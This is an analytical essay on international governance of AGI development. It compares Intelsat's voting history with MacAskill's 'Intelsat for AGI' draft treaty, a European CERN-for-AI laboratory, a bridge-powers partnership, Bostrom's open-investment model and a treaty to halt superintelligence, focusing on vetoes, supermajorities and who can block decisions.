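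In one of the most important early decisions, the American government successfully pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth. AT&T had worked on satellites in lower orbits. Geostationary satellites could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations, so the choice also benefited many partners. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States was willing to trade away later influence because it cared most about early decisions like this one.

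By 1968 the partners' main complaints were about the manager and the veto. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), an internal American paper, found broad agreement on a governing body with weighted votes and some kind of assembly for all members. Opinions varied widely on who should manage the network. The United States wanted to keep COMSAT, at least for the time being. Several countries wanted an international secretariat. France suggested both, with COMSAT doing the technical work and a secretariat handling money and policy.

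The argument continued in public at a conference in Washington in February and March 1969. Canada, West Germany and India jointly proposed a new management body. The document list of the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) includes separate papers from Belgium and France, the United Kingdom, and Switzerland. Many partners did not want one member's company to run a system they all owned, though COMSAT may have managed it well.

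### Launches and the limits of a vote

Launches were among the reserved decisions, so partners could help decide when Intelsat launched a satellite and who it bought the launch from. They had no vote on whether the United States would launch a satellite for anyone else. Under the agreement, members also did not share the cost of developing rockets, and their right to use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties did not cover inventions related to launching.

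This became a problem when Europeans wanted their own satellites. France and West Germany built two experimental communications satellites, both called Symphonie, but had no suitable European rocket to launch them. The United States launched them in 1974 and 1975, but only on condition that they would not compete commercially with Intelsat. The dispute strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, which became Ariane. American officials also worried that launching a separate Canadian satellite would make it harder to refuse a European one.

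During the talks on the permanent agreement, officials also disagreed about what would happen if Intelsat's future assembly objected to a separate European system. In a letter, a State Department official asked for clearer treaty language on this point, wanting to protect Intelsat while also securing European help with the American space programme that would follow the Apollo moon missions. The Europeans could therefore use that help as leverage in the Intelsat talks.

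An AGI project could have a similar gap. Partners that left to build their own models would still need American chips, and a vote on how the project used its chips would not help them buy their own.

### From 61% to 40%

The 1964 agreement set a timetable for its replacement. The Committee had to report by the start of 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and members were to aim for new arrangements by 1 January 1970. But the interim terms had no expiry date and stayed in force until the new ones were ready. This suited the American negotiators, who had wanted to extend the interim period for as long as possible. The new agreements took effect in February 1973, so terms that favoured the United States lasted more than three years beyond the target.

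In October 1967 the United States proposed capping any member's votes at 50% and requiring a two-thirds majority for all substantive decisions. This apparent concession would have left the United States with a veto for as long as it held more than a third of the votes, which it expected to do for at least three to five years. European governments responded in October 1968 that no group of up to three of the largest investors should be able to impose or block a decision through their votes alone.

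Doyle and Miller judged that the United States could not obtain a permanent veto. They preferred a rule that no one or two members could block a decision, because it would leave the American voting share intact. They thought the rule would do little harm, since the United States could almost certainly find two other members to side with it on an important matter. They also advised getting something in return for giving up the veto, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for a set number of years.

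The United States could not rely on its 61% to win the negotiations. A companion paper in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* recommended one vote per government at the conference, because the other members would resent weighted voting and see it as proof that Washington wanted to dominate. The United States would then have the same single vote as each of the 62 other members. However, a US delegation draft in a memorandum from COMSAT (1969) would have brought the new agreement into force only once two-thirds of the members had signed, and only if they held at least 80% of the investment. The other members together held far less than 80%, so the agreement could not have taken effect without the United States.

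The negotiations took three conferences and more than two years. Japan and Australia, which had entered the original talks as a counterweight to Europe, proposed the compromise that became the basis for the final draft. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the network the country used, and created a procedure for members that wanted separate satellite systems.

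The new organisation had an Assembly of Parties, in which each government had one vote, and a Meeting of Signatories for the bodies that had invested. A Board of Governors, with seats based on investment, supervised the daily work. Forethought summarises the new voting rule as two-thirds for substantive decisions. That rule alone would still have given a member with a 40% share a veto, so the Board could act either with two-thirds of the votes, if at least four governors agreed, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. Three members could no longer impose or block a decision, which was what the Europeans had asked for in 1968.

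COMSAT lost the management role more slowly, continuing under a contract during a transition that lasted until 1979. In 1974 it was still arranging launches and preparing operating plans for the Board to adopt, according to COMSAT (1974). This resembles the exchange Doyle and Miller had suggested, in which the United States gave up its veto and its company kept the management role for several more years.

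## The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal and its voting rules

In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published "Intelsat for AGI", a proposal with a draft treaty that would apply the Intelsat model to AGI. He and Hadshar had already recommended weighted votes, with supermajorities for important decisions, but they left open who should join, how to divide the votes and how to enforce the rules. The new proposal answers the first two questions in detail and the third in part. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and invites criticism. The voting rules need criticism because the main text gives partners a firm veto, while the draft treaty may give them none.

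### Members, money and the ban on outside training

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because of their place in the chip supply chain. MacAskill hopes some of the partners will form a coalition before approaching Washington, which would give them more bargaining power, as it did for the Europeans in 1964.

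Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, and Forethought suggests it might get a discount for providing chip factories. But its government would have no founder's vote, even though it has perhaps the most leverage over the project's chips because TSMC is Taiwanese.

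Other governments and companies could join by buying equity, a share in the project's ownership and profits. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors. Companies would share in the profits but could not vote.

The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI (MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would gladly accept that for a lead that lets the developers stop and start. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, while Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, though the two estimates may not cover the same costs. If the eight partners paid 15% of the bill, they would owe about $150 billion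 by MacAskill's estimate or $1 billion by the other, so they would need a better estimate before signing.

Members would also give up training frontier models on their own. The draft treaty limits each training run to a total of 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP). To exceed this limit, a member needs the project's approval and must accept oversight to check that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The project can change the limit as training methods improve.

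States outside the project could be "in good standing" if they respect the same limit and do not attack members, including through cyberattacks. They would receive a fraction of the profits and a share of newly valuable resources, and they could pay for access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips only among the benefits of membership, so these states apparently could not buy them. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

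### Nine major decisions

The draft treaty calls its reserved decisions "major decisions" and lists nine:

1. which AI company to hire;
2. constraints on the model specification, for example to stop the AI being loyal to a single country or person;
3. when to deploy a model;
4. whether to pass intellectual property, and the right to sell products based on it, to private companies;
5. when to release a model's weights;
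6. whether to exclude a would-be member that is willing to pay and obey the rules;
7. whether a non-member is in good standing;
8. amendments to the treaty;
9. enforcement of the project's agreements.

The list is open-ended, since the draft says that major decisions "include" these nine. The draft does not specify who would decide whether another decision is major. If that question went to a simple majority vote of the board, the United States could settle it alone.

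"When to deploy a model" might cover only external release, or it might also cover internal use. This matters because a model that helps to build its successor could speed up the project long before it is released. A rule limited to external release would not have covered the Medicare breach, which happened during an evaluation. It is also unclear whether the clause covers withdrawing a model. The partners could block a release, but they could not force a withdrawal without the United States, which has enough votes to block it whether the threshold is two-thirds or a simple majority.

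Military use is missing from the list. The project's stated aim includes preventing "destructive or destabilising applications", but using a model to plan cyberattacks would be an ordinary decision unless the board treated it as deployment. Compute allocation is also missing. Half the chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, but the draft does not specify who would divide them between training, safety research and each country's users. In a shortage, the United States could use its majority to put its own users first.

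The partners also have no explicit power to halt a training run. The closest provision is a separate clause that requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy. Such a policy requires stronger safeguards as a model's abilities grow, and it can require a pause. Partners could insist that the policy include a fixed test, so that a run would stop without another vote if the model failed. But the draft does not specify who would judge the result, and partners could not stop a run that the policy allowed.

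The list leaves out permission for outside training runs, changes to the 10^27 limit, and budgets, which needed allied votes in Intelsat. Under the proposal as written, the United States could approve an outside run by an American company and refuse one by a German company, and no partner could overrule it.

Two of the listed decisions could also work against the partners. The United States can block any major decision, so making enforcement a major decision lets it block enforcement against itself. The draft also sets no deadline for members to agree on constraints for the model specification, has no fallback rule if they cannot agree, and does not forbid training in the meantime. Because the rest of the specification is an ordinary matter, a deadlock could leave the United States free to write the whole document. Partners could prevent this by making agreed constraints a condition for starting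 the training run.

### Counting the votes

Equity would determine voting power. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. States in good standing would hold 10%, with half split equally between countries and half split by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

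In the main text, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Any four founders can therefore block it, however few votes they hold. The four chip-supply countries could do this together, as could the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which are the other Five Eyes members. The United States needs the agreement of five of its eight partners, so even with all four Five Eyes partners it still needs at least one chip-supply country.

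The share requirement can be even harder to meet. The United States needs 14.7 points from other members, and the eight partners together have 15. Without votes from outside the founding group, it could not lose any partner with more than a third of a point. Votes from other states would give it more ways to reach two-thirds.

The draft treaty drops the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Forethought gives no reason, so this may be an oversight, but it makes decisions harder to block. Blocking takes more than 33.3 points, and the eight partners and the states in good standing hold only 25, so they would need more than 8.3 points from states that had bought equity. The draft also does not limit how much equity one state can buy. If China, which MacAskill wants to join, bought all 23 points available, it and the United States would hold 75 and could pass any major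 decision even if all eight of America's allied partners opposed it. Such an alliance is unlikely, but the founders' condition would prevent it from overriding the partners.

Companies cause a further problem because their equity carries no vote. Suppose that their points drop out of the total and that states in good standing can vote. The United States then needs less support as companies buy more:

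| Who has bought the 23 points | Points that can vote | Two-thirds of them | Points the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 23, companies none | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| States 13, companies 10 | 90 | 60.0 | 8.0 |
| States 3, companies 20 | 80 | 53.3 | 1.3 |
| States none, companies 23 | 77 | 51.3 | None |

Once companies hold 22 points, the United States has two-thirds of the votes. If they hold all 23, it has 67.5% and can make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

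The votes would also total 77 before anyone bought equity. MacAskill wants the project to sell equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the United States could have two-thirds of the votes at the start. Partners would therefore have the least influence when the project chooses a company and writes its first model specification, which are the decisions that are hardest to change later.

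The result would reverse if a major decision needed two-thirds of all equity, including points that carry no vote. The threshold would then stay at 66.7 points. With companies holding 23 points, the United States would need 14.7 of the 25 points that other states hold, and the eight founders could block it on their own. The draft does not specify which counting method applies.

The draft also leaves unclear whether states in good standing can vote. It gives votes in proportion to equity, which these states hold. But it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and board seats depend on investment, which these states have not made. If their 10 points carry no vote, the United States alone reaches two-thirds of the vote once companies have bought 12 points.

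The founders' condition is therefore the rule that protects the partners, and it works the same way regardless of who buys the equity or how the project counts the votes. Intelsat instead set its threshold at a fixed margin above the largest member's share, which also prevented the United States from acting alone. MacAskill would back the votes with kill switches in the data centres and model weights split between the founders, but he suspects that the United States would not accept the kill switches.

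This protection covers only the founders. When Forethought's proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the Five Eyes would hold 67% of the votes and could rule the world permanently. All nine founders together would hold that share; the Five Eyes would hold less, and under the main text they would be one founder short of the number required. The objection still applies to the nine, since their 67 points are enough to outvote everyone else on every major decision. A country that bought 10 points would get profits and a seat on the board, but it could not block anything the founders agreed on.

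### Why the list is short

MacAskill argues for limiting the partners to a few decisions because this makes the United States more likely to accept the project and makes the project less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Forethought argues that letting the United States "call the shots day to day" would still secure most of the benefits of an international project.

This depends on what the benefits are. MacAskill thinks most of them come from a monopoly on building AGI, which would let the project slow down, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Partners do not need to approve electricity contracts to achieve either. They do need some control over whom the AI obeys, which the vote on the model specification could provide. But a government could also abuse AGI without releasing anything to the public, by using it for policing or war or by keeping the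 strongest model for itself. The argument therefore supports a short list of shared decisions, but with military and internal use added to those in the draft.

### What might persuade the United States

Sharing the costs is one straightforward incentive. MacAskill also expects American researchers to be more willing to work for an international project than for their own government, particularly if they dislike the president. He expects them to accept stricter security too. Partners could promise the project priority access to chips, or even sell the most advanced ones only to it. They could also help persuade TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, to expand production.

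Partners could also make threats. The four chip-supply countries could withhold chips or equipment, or offer them to China. Partners could also close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on it, or buy chips for use only in a joint project. They could start their own project, as France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war, which he thinks some governments might consider if they believed they were about to lose all power.

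Most of these threats are implausible today, so Forethought distinguishes two situations. In the first, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and sharing the cost is a relatively strong reason to cooperate. In the second, they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and both sides might go much further. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second situation, but that the first is more likely to occur.

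He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States, which would still control most of what happens. That is plausible for the draft treaty, under which the United States could sometimes pass major decisions alone. It is less plausible for the founders' condition, which partners would need more leverage to get because it requires more of the United States.

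The four chip-supply countries may also lose leverage. MacAskill and Hadshar describe TSMC and ASML as irreplaceable for now, and think allies have more bargaining power over AGI than they had over satellites. But they note that this power could shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. A refusal to sell new machines would not disable chips already running in American data centres. The four countries therefore have a strong reason to settle the voting rules before the project buys its hardware.

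### A narrower monopoly

The proposal's summary would ban all frontier training outside the project, but its draft treaty would allow large outside runs with approval if the models cannot meaningfully automate AI research.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for the narrower ban. MacAskill considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because it could make steady progress explosive and a small lead decisive. He would give the project a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at AI research, chip design or other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build powerful models for other purposes. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance orders to encourage AI that helps people forecast, negotiate and make policy.

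This would let partner states keep their own AI industries and depend less on the project. It could also reduce outsiders' incentive to race, since they would have access to many advanced systems.

MacAskill describes two ways to apply the ban. Companies could be required to get permission for every training run above the limit, which the project would grant if it trusted them and they accepted oversight. Or they could train without permission, but producing a model with the forbidden abilities would be illegal. The first option is more restrictive but less risky. He thinks either could work because only a handful of companies could afford such runs. The project could test models at intervals during training or place its own supervisors in the companies, and penalties could include prison.

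A reader asked where the line between permitted and banned models would be. A model that is good at writing software will usually be able to write software for AI research too, so the line would divide one of the most profitable uses of AI. MacAskill compares the ban with laws against financial fraud, which work without listing every possible fraud. But courts that are independent of the companies involved decide what counts as fraud, whereas a board on which one state holds a majority might decide which of its competitors' models go too far. MacAskill worries about missing a dangerous ability, or about other people retraining a permitted model to do something forbidden, and he is unsure whether the approach is technically possible.

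### Interim terms

The draft treaty is meant to be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why. If the project gained enough power to become a world government, whoever controlled the board would control that government, because the board would probably have the final say over the model specification and therefore over how the AI behaves. MacAskill and Hadshar think people would design better institutions for that situation after more thought and with AGI's help, so they do not want the founders to settle the matter permanently.

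In the meantime, the proposal would use fixed, weighted votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. If every country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The proposal acknowledges that fixed weights could also become very unfair if populations changed enough.

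A deadline for new terms helps partners only if they still have bargaining power when it arrives. Intelsat's partners could expect the American lead to shrink, and the American vote did fall from 61% to 40%. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that American dominance in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to accept a similar trade. The draft treaty has no provision for a missed deadline. If the old terms continued, as they did in Intelsat, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree to new ones. Partners would do better with terms that shift in their favour automatically, or with a rule that bars new training runs after the deadline until members sign a replacement.

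In another companion note, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, Forethought suggests negotiating earlier. It proposes that the United States promise to pause frontier development for a month once an expert panel decides that an intelligence explosion is beginning. Countries that also paused could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources and the protection of democracy. The convention might lead to an international project.

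The delegates would provide only "input", and the United States would probably still decide. MacAskill considered giving other countries more power but thinks this would be much less feasible. He also discusses the objection that the United States could ignore the treaties once it had superintelligence. He replies that it might choose to keep its word, or that the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as an agreement to develop the technology further together. But a joint project would enforce the treaties only if partners had real power within it, so its voting rules would still have to be settled. A reader was more worried that the explosion might never happen, or that experts might announce it too early, while governments neglected the dangers of gradual progress.

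### Doubts about the whole plan

The LessWrong reader who criticised the votes also doubted that other countries would accept them. They argued that China would want more say, that Europe had become wary of the United States over Greenland, and that people elsewhere would have no vote in a project that might govern them. Forethought concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the best the United States would accept.

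Forethought also offers a more controversial defence, that adding the rest of the world would achieve less than avoiding rule by one person. Replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. This defence depends on valuing each tenfold increase equally, which the excluded billions have little reason to accept. MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% agreed. The survey shows that attitudes differ, but not how governments would vote on a board.

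Another reader of Forethought's proposal asked about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. The reader thought it failed because the arms race had already begun, as the AI race between the United States and China has now. MacAskill's plan tries to deal with this by offering rivals profits and access in return for staying below the training limit. But China would have to give up its own frontier models for a share in a project that the United States controls, and the draft lets the founders decide whether China is in good standing.

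Another risk is that the project would spread the technology to more countries. In reply to a reader of the Intelsat paper, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that members could commit to strong security and share only some of the technology. They also suggest that countries with a stake in the project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves. They think some spread could be useful because it would reduce the concentration of power.

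MacAskill himself worries that the project would be an unusual form of government, make worse decisions, and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. A third LessWrong reader disputed the last point, arguing that one company could easily pull ahead of the rest, and that even several chief executives, perhaps all American, might think more alike than the leaders of several countries. But differences among those leaders would limit the project's power only if its voting rules let some of them block a decision.

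MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research. In a note to the published version, Forethought reports that he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it is more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted, and that companies would make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both weaken the case for building AGI in a single project, whatever its voting rules.

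## Other AI proposals: joint laboratories, shareholding and a two-state council

MacAskill starts from an American majority and asks how partners could check it. Four other proposals, all from 2025, take different approaches. One is for a mainly European laboratory, and another is for a partnership of mid-sized powers that would compete with the United States and China. A third would let foreigners buy shares in an American AGI company. The fourth is a treaty to stop AI development, under which the United States and China would jointly control the rules.

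| Design | Who acts for the states | What needs their agreement | If they don't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| European laboratory | A board with one representative per full member | Leadership, membership, safety rules, major scaling and releases | Not specified |
| Mid-sized powers | Left to the founders | Left to the founders | Left to the founders |
| Shares in a company | Any state that buys voting shares, while the host government regulates | Whatever company law and the charter put to shareholders | Directors and managers carry on within the host's rules |
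| Halt treaty | The United States and China | Policy, budget, surprise inspections and lasting changes to the limits | The change fails, or lapses after 30 days if it was urgent |

### A European laboratory

In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, modelled on the European particle physics centre. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already called for something similar. The founders would be the EU countries, their neighbours in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would need €30–35 billion for its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so the laboratory would struggle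 to match American companies on computing power. But no member would dominate it the way the United States would dominate an "Intelsat for AGI".

Ultimate control would rest with a Member Representative Board of political representatives, one for each full member. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer them to scientists or industry leaders because AI is becoming political anyway, and they think a neutral-looking board would invite influence through the back door. The board would:

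- appoint the executive director and replace them if necessary;
- choose the first members of two expert boards;
- set the terms of membership and oversee expansion;
- approve significant decisions to scale up programmes or spread models;
- approve a safety framework, much like the responsible scaling policy in MacAskill's draft;
- approve a plan for changing the laboratory's own governance;
- decide whether managers may add another layer of management.

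The executive director and four other directors would make the remaining decisions and report to the board every quarter. The blueprint warns against letting governments steer the funding of individual programmes, because each government might favour projects that help its own industries. The board's list of decisions does not mention military use or whom the models should obey, though members could perhaps deal with both through the safety framework.

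Each country's votes could depend partly on how much it invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Strategic decisions, such as expansion and changes to how the laboratory operates, could need two supermajorities, one of all full members and one of the founders. The second vote would protect the founders from the dilution that threatened Intelsat's European members. But the blueprint leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, so it isn't yet clear which countries could block a release. The European Commission might also get a seat to break ties. That would help only with decisions made by simple majority, and the blueprint doesn't list any.

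Two boards of independent experts would advise the governments. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory is keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would recommend when to scale up a programme or distribute a model more widely, and would check that staff follow the safety framework. The member states would approve the significant decisions the second board proposes. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director could also take a release straight to the member states. If not, the board could block a release by not proposing it.

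The laboratory would publish its early models, then license the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms, and finally keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them. Each move to a more restrictive stage would probably cause a dispute, because companies that had built on freely available models would then have to pay or apply for access. Partial members would pay less than full members, get only the less sensitive products and research, and have no vote.

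The governance plan contains the blueprint's most useful idea for keeping a project fast. Members would agree in advance that new checks take effect once models reach certain abilities. These might include extra oversight of large releases or stricter vetting of staff. The laboratory could then work quickly while its models are fairly harmless and accept more delay later. The blueprint doesn't specify who would rule that a model has crossed a threshold. One passage also requires the executive director to approve the plan, which would let the director block new limits on their own power, and the board's best answer would be to replace the director.

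Petropoulos and colleagues also want rules for suspending a full member's voting rights, cutting off its access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expelling it. Grounds would include passing on technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. They cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example of what to avoid. But a country that repeatedly blocks a release for safety reasons may look obstructive to the others. Unless the rules define obstruction, or an independent body judges it, the majority could punish a minority for using the protection the supermajority rule was meant to give it.

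The blueprint recommends a joint undertaking as the legal form. The EU can set up this kind of body for research with companies and, in some cases, with non-EU countries, and doing so is much quicker than negotiating a new international organisation. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for European supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. It then had trouble hiring, and added only 21 people in 2023 to reach a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues blame an unclear division of responsibilities. However, in the audit report they cite, EuroHPC says that it had few administrators and needed rare specialists, so the case is weak evidence that governance caused the delay.

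The legal form also creates a problem for the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would exist under an EU regulation, and these three countries have no vote on EU regulations. They would need a separate agreement to stop the EU from changing their rights as founders.

### A partnership without the United States or China

Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have AI researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They want managers to be autonomous under the members' oversight, but they don't list which decisions members should reserve for themselves or suggest a voting rule, because they don't want to pre-empt the founders' sovereign choices. This makes the proposal easier for governments to support but postpones the hardest bargaining.

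The memo is more specific about sharing costs and benefits. Members could contribute money, chips, data or researchers and receive licences either on equal terms or in proportion to what they put in. Some countries could join only as research partners. The partnership would have a few main sites, fewer than the number of members, to bring enough talent together. Some governments would therefore pay for a laboratory in another country, and the choice of sites could divide members before the partnership had built a model.

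Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a group of countries would find it harder than a single country to withhold its technology from others, because the members' interests would differ. But if sharing a model needed a supermajority, the same disagreement would stop the model from being shared.

According to the memo, the project would strengthen its members in international negotiations on AI even if it never takes the lead. That is plausible, because a country can more easily refuse a bad offer when it has an alternative. In 1964 the Europeans had no credible rival satellite network, but bargaining as a bloc still helped them. A joint AI project would give the bridge powers both an alternative and practice in acting together.

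How much this helps depends on the quality of the project's models. Bridge powers can already download free models, which the memo puts about three months behind the best closed models in some abilities and more than six months behind in general. A joint model at that level would be a more reliable supply, since no foreign company could change the licence or stop releasing new versions. But it would give the US government little reason to concede votes in an American-led project.

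To do better, the partnership would need far more computing power or better methods. The memo's plan relies on five EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If every chip were worth two H100s, they would provide a million H100-equivalents, about 6% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI has already counted worldwide. The memo presents talent as a way to make up some of the difference, and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent available to the bridge powers because it includes people who left them for American companies.

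Washington could also respond to a rival project by restricting the American chips it would depend on. A group that had put €30 billion into its own laboratory would enter talks on a joint project with more experience and a better alternative to a deal, but with less money to offer towards the American costs.

### Shares with votes and shares without

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to companies and letting the rest of the world buy shares in them. He considers versions with one company and with several, and mostly assumes that they would be American. He trusts established property and company law more than an organisation designed for AGI. He also thinks that influential people in many countries would defend a company's independence if they owned part of it. The plan would need no treaty, so governments and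 companies could start immediately.

Foreigners would gain influence by buying shares, but some shares would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, each share earns a part of the profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. If investors around the world hold 900,000 class A shares and a few founders hold 1,000 class C shares, the founders control the company by 1,000,000 votes to 900,000 while receiving about 0.1% of its profits.

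Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like profits and votes to be widely spread. He would even encourage strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. But class B and C shares might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, so a rival could own 20% of the company and have a much smaller share of the votes.

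Votes would also give shareholders only indirect control. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and vote on matters such as mergers, while directors and managers decide which products to develop and who may buy them. A foreign government with a fifth of the votes could help choose directors who share its views on safety, but it could not delay a release itself unless the charter gave shareholders that right.

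Under Bostrom's plan, the United States, as host, could forbid a product it considered unsafe, halt the development of more advanced models until they met its standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. It might also restrict sales abroad for military reasons. American law already lets the government require defence contractors to fill its orders first. The government can also block foreign investments, or restrict what foreign investors may vote on and what information they receive.

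Shareholders could therefore sometimes block the release of a model that Washington would allow, by electing directors who oppose it, but they could not make the company release a model that Washington had forbidden. Even if foreigners had owned half of Anthropic in June 2026, the American order would still have cut off its foreign customers.

Bostrom lists five other ways for foreign governments to exert influence. They could regulate AI products at home, use diplomacy, or rely on any treaties they had signed with the United States. If the company were a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a public mission, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory.

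Bostrom also suggests giving *M* countries a cryptographic key each and designing the data centres to run only while at least *N* of them keep sending approval. Stopping the machines would then take any *M* − *N* + 1 countries, or six if there are nine countries and *N* = 4. He intends this to protect investors if the United States tries to take over the company. Shutting down the data centres would be a crude way to settle a dispute over a single release, because it would stop all other work there as well.

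Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a project run by the American government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for worldwide share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. It would be 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity.

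A joint project does better on this measure than a purely American one. If a group containing a fraction *p* of the world's people shares control equally among them and excludes everyone else, the score is 1 − *p*. The nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have about 9% of the world's population, so it would score 0.91, or somewhat more because of the American majority. Open investment is therefore not clearly fairer than a joint project. Bostrom's figure is also for ownership, and control would be more concentrated if some shares had 1,000 votes.

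Companies can act quickly, but Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI begins to improve very fast. He suggests that the host government might then work unusually closely with the company, through frequent meetings, officials inside the company or a formal partnership. This would speed up their joint decisions but move the important ones further from foreign shareholders. Bostrom accepts that these shareholders may need extra safeguards.

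### A treaty that acts first and votes later

Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want development to stop, possibly for decades. (Adrien Abecassis, who co-wrote the Oxford memo, is a different person.) They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and fear that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Within 120 days, members must move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

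The draft gives lasting control to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves surprise inspections and appoints the head of a technical body. It decides by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

If waiting for the Council to agree would create a security risk, an emergency rule lets the technical body's director-general immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. For example, if researchers found a way to get dangerous abilities from a training run of only 10^23 FLOP, the director-general could lower the limit that day. After 30 days the old limit would return unless both the United States and China had approved the new one.

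This fallback rule has the opposite effect to Intelsat's, because the deadline cancels a decision instead of making it easier to pass. A Council member that dislikes a decision can therefore block it by withholding approval for a month, without having to argue its case.

The draft leaves two gaps in the rule. It is unclear whether a Council member could use its general veto before the 30 days are up. If so, an emergency change might last only until the first objection. The draft also doesn't forbid the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31. The Council can recall the director-general, but this presumably requires consensus too, so one country could protect a director-general who repeatedly overrode the other.

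Permission to train is slower, because inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve each monitored run in writing before it starts. The technical body can pause a run on its own if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

In a treaty against superintelligence, slow approval does little harm. A project trying to build AGI could not wait for slow approval in its daily work, but it might borrow the treaty's emergency rule for pauses. Its manager could halt a dangerous run immediately and give members a month to consider the evidence. The project would need to choose carefully what happens if members don't vote. If the pause lapsed without a vote to extend it, a lead state that wanted to continue could just wait for it to expire.

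Other states would have little power under the treaty. If France wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, it would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but it would have no vote on American or Chinese runs. Each member would have a representative in the division that oversees research restrictions, and the Council could invite others to join its discussions. Any member could request a surprise inspection, but the United States and China would both have to agree to it. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own suspected sites, which no other country could do. The two would rely partly on their own intelligence services to check on each other, and the technical body would have to give them all its information unfiltered.

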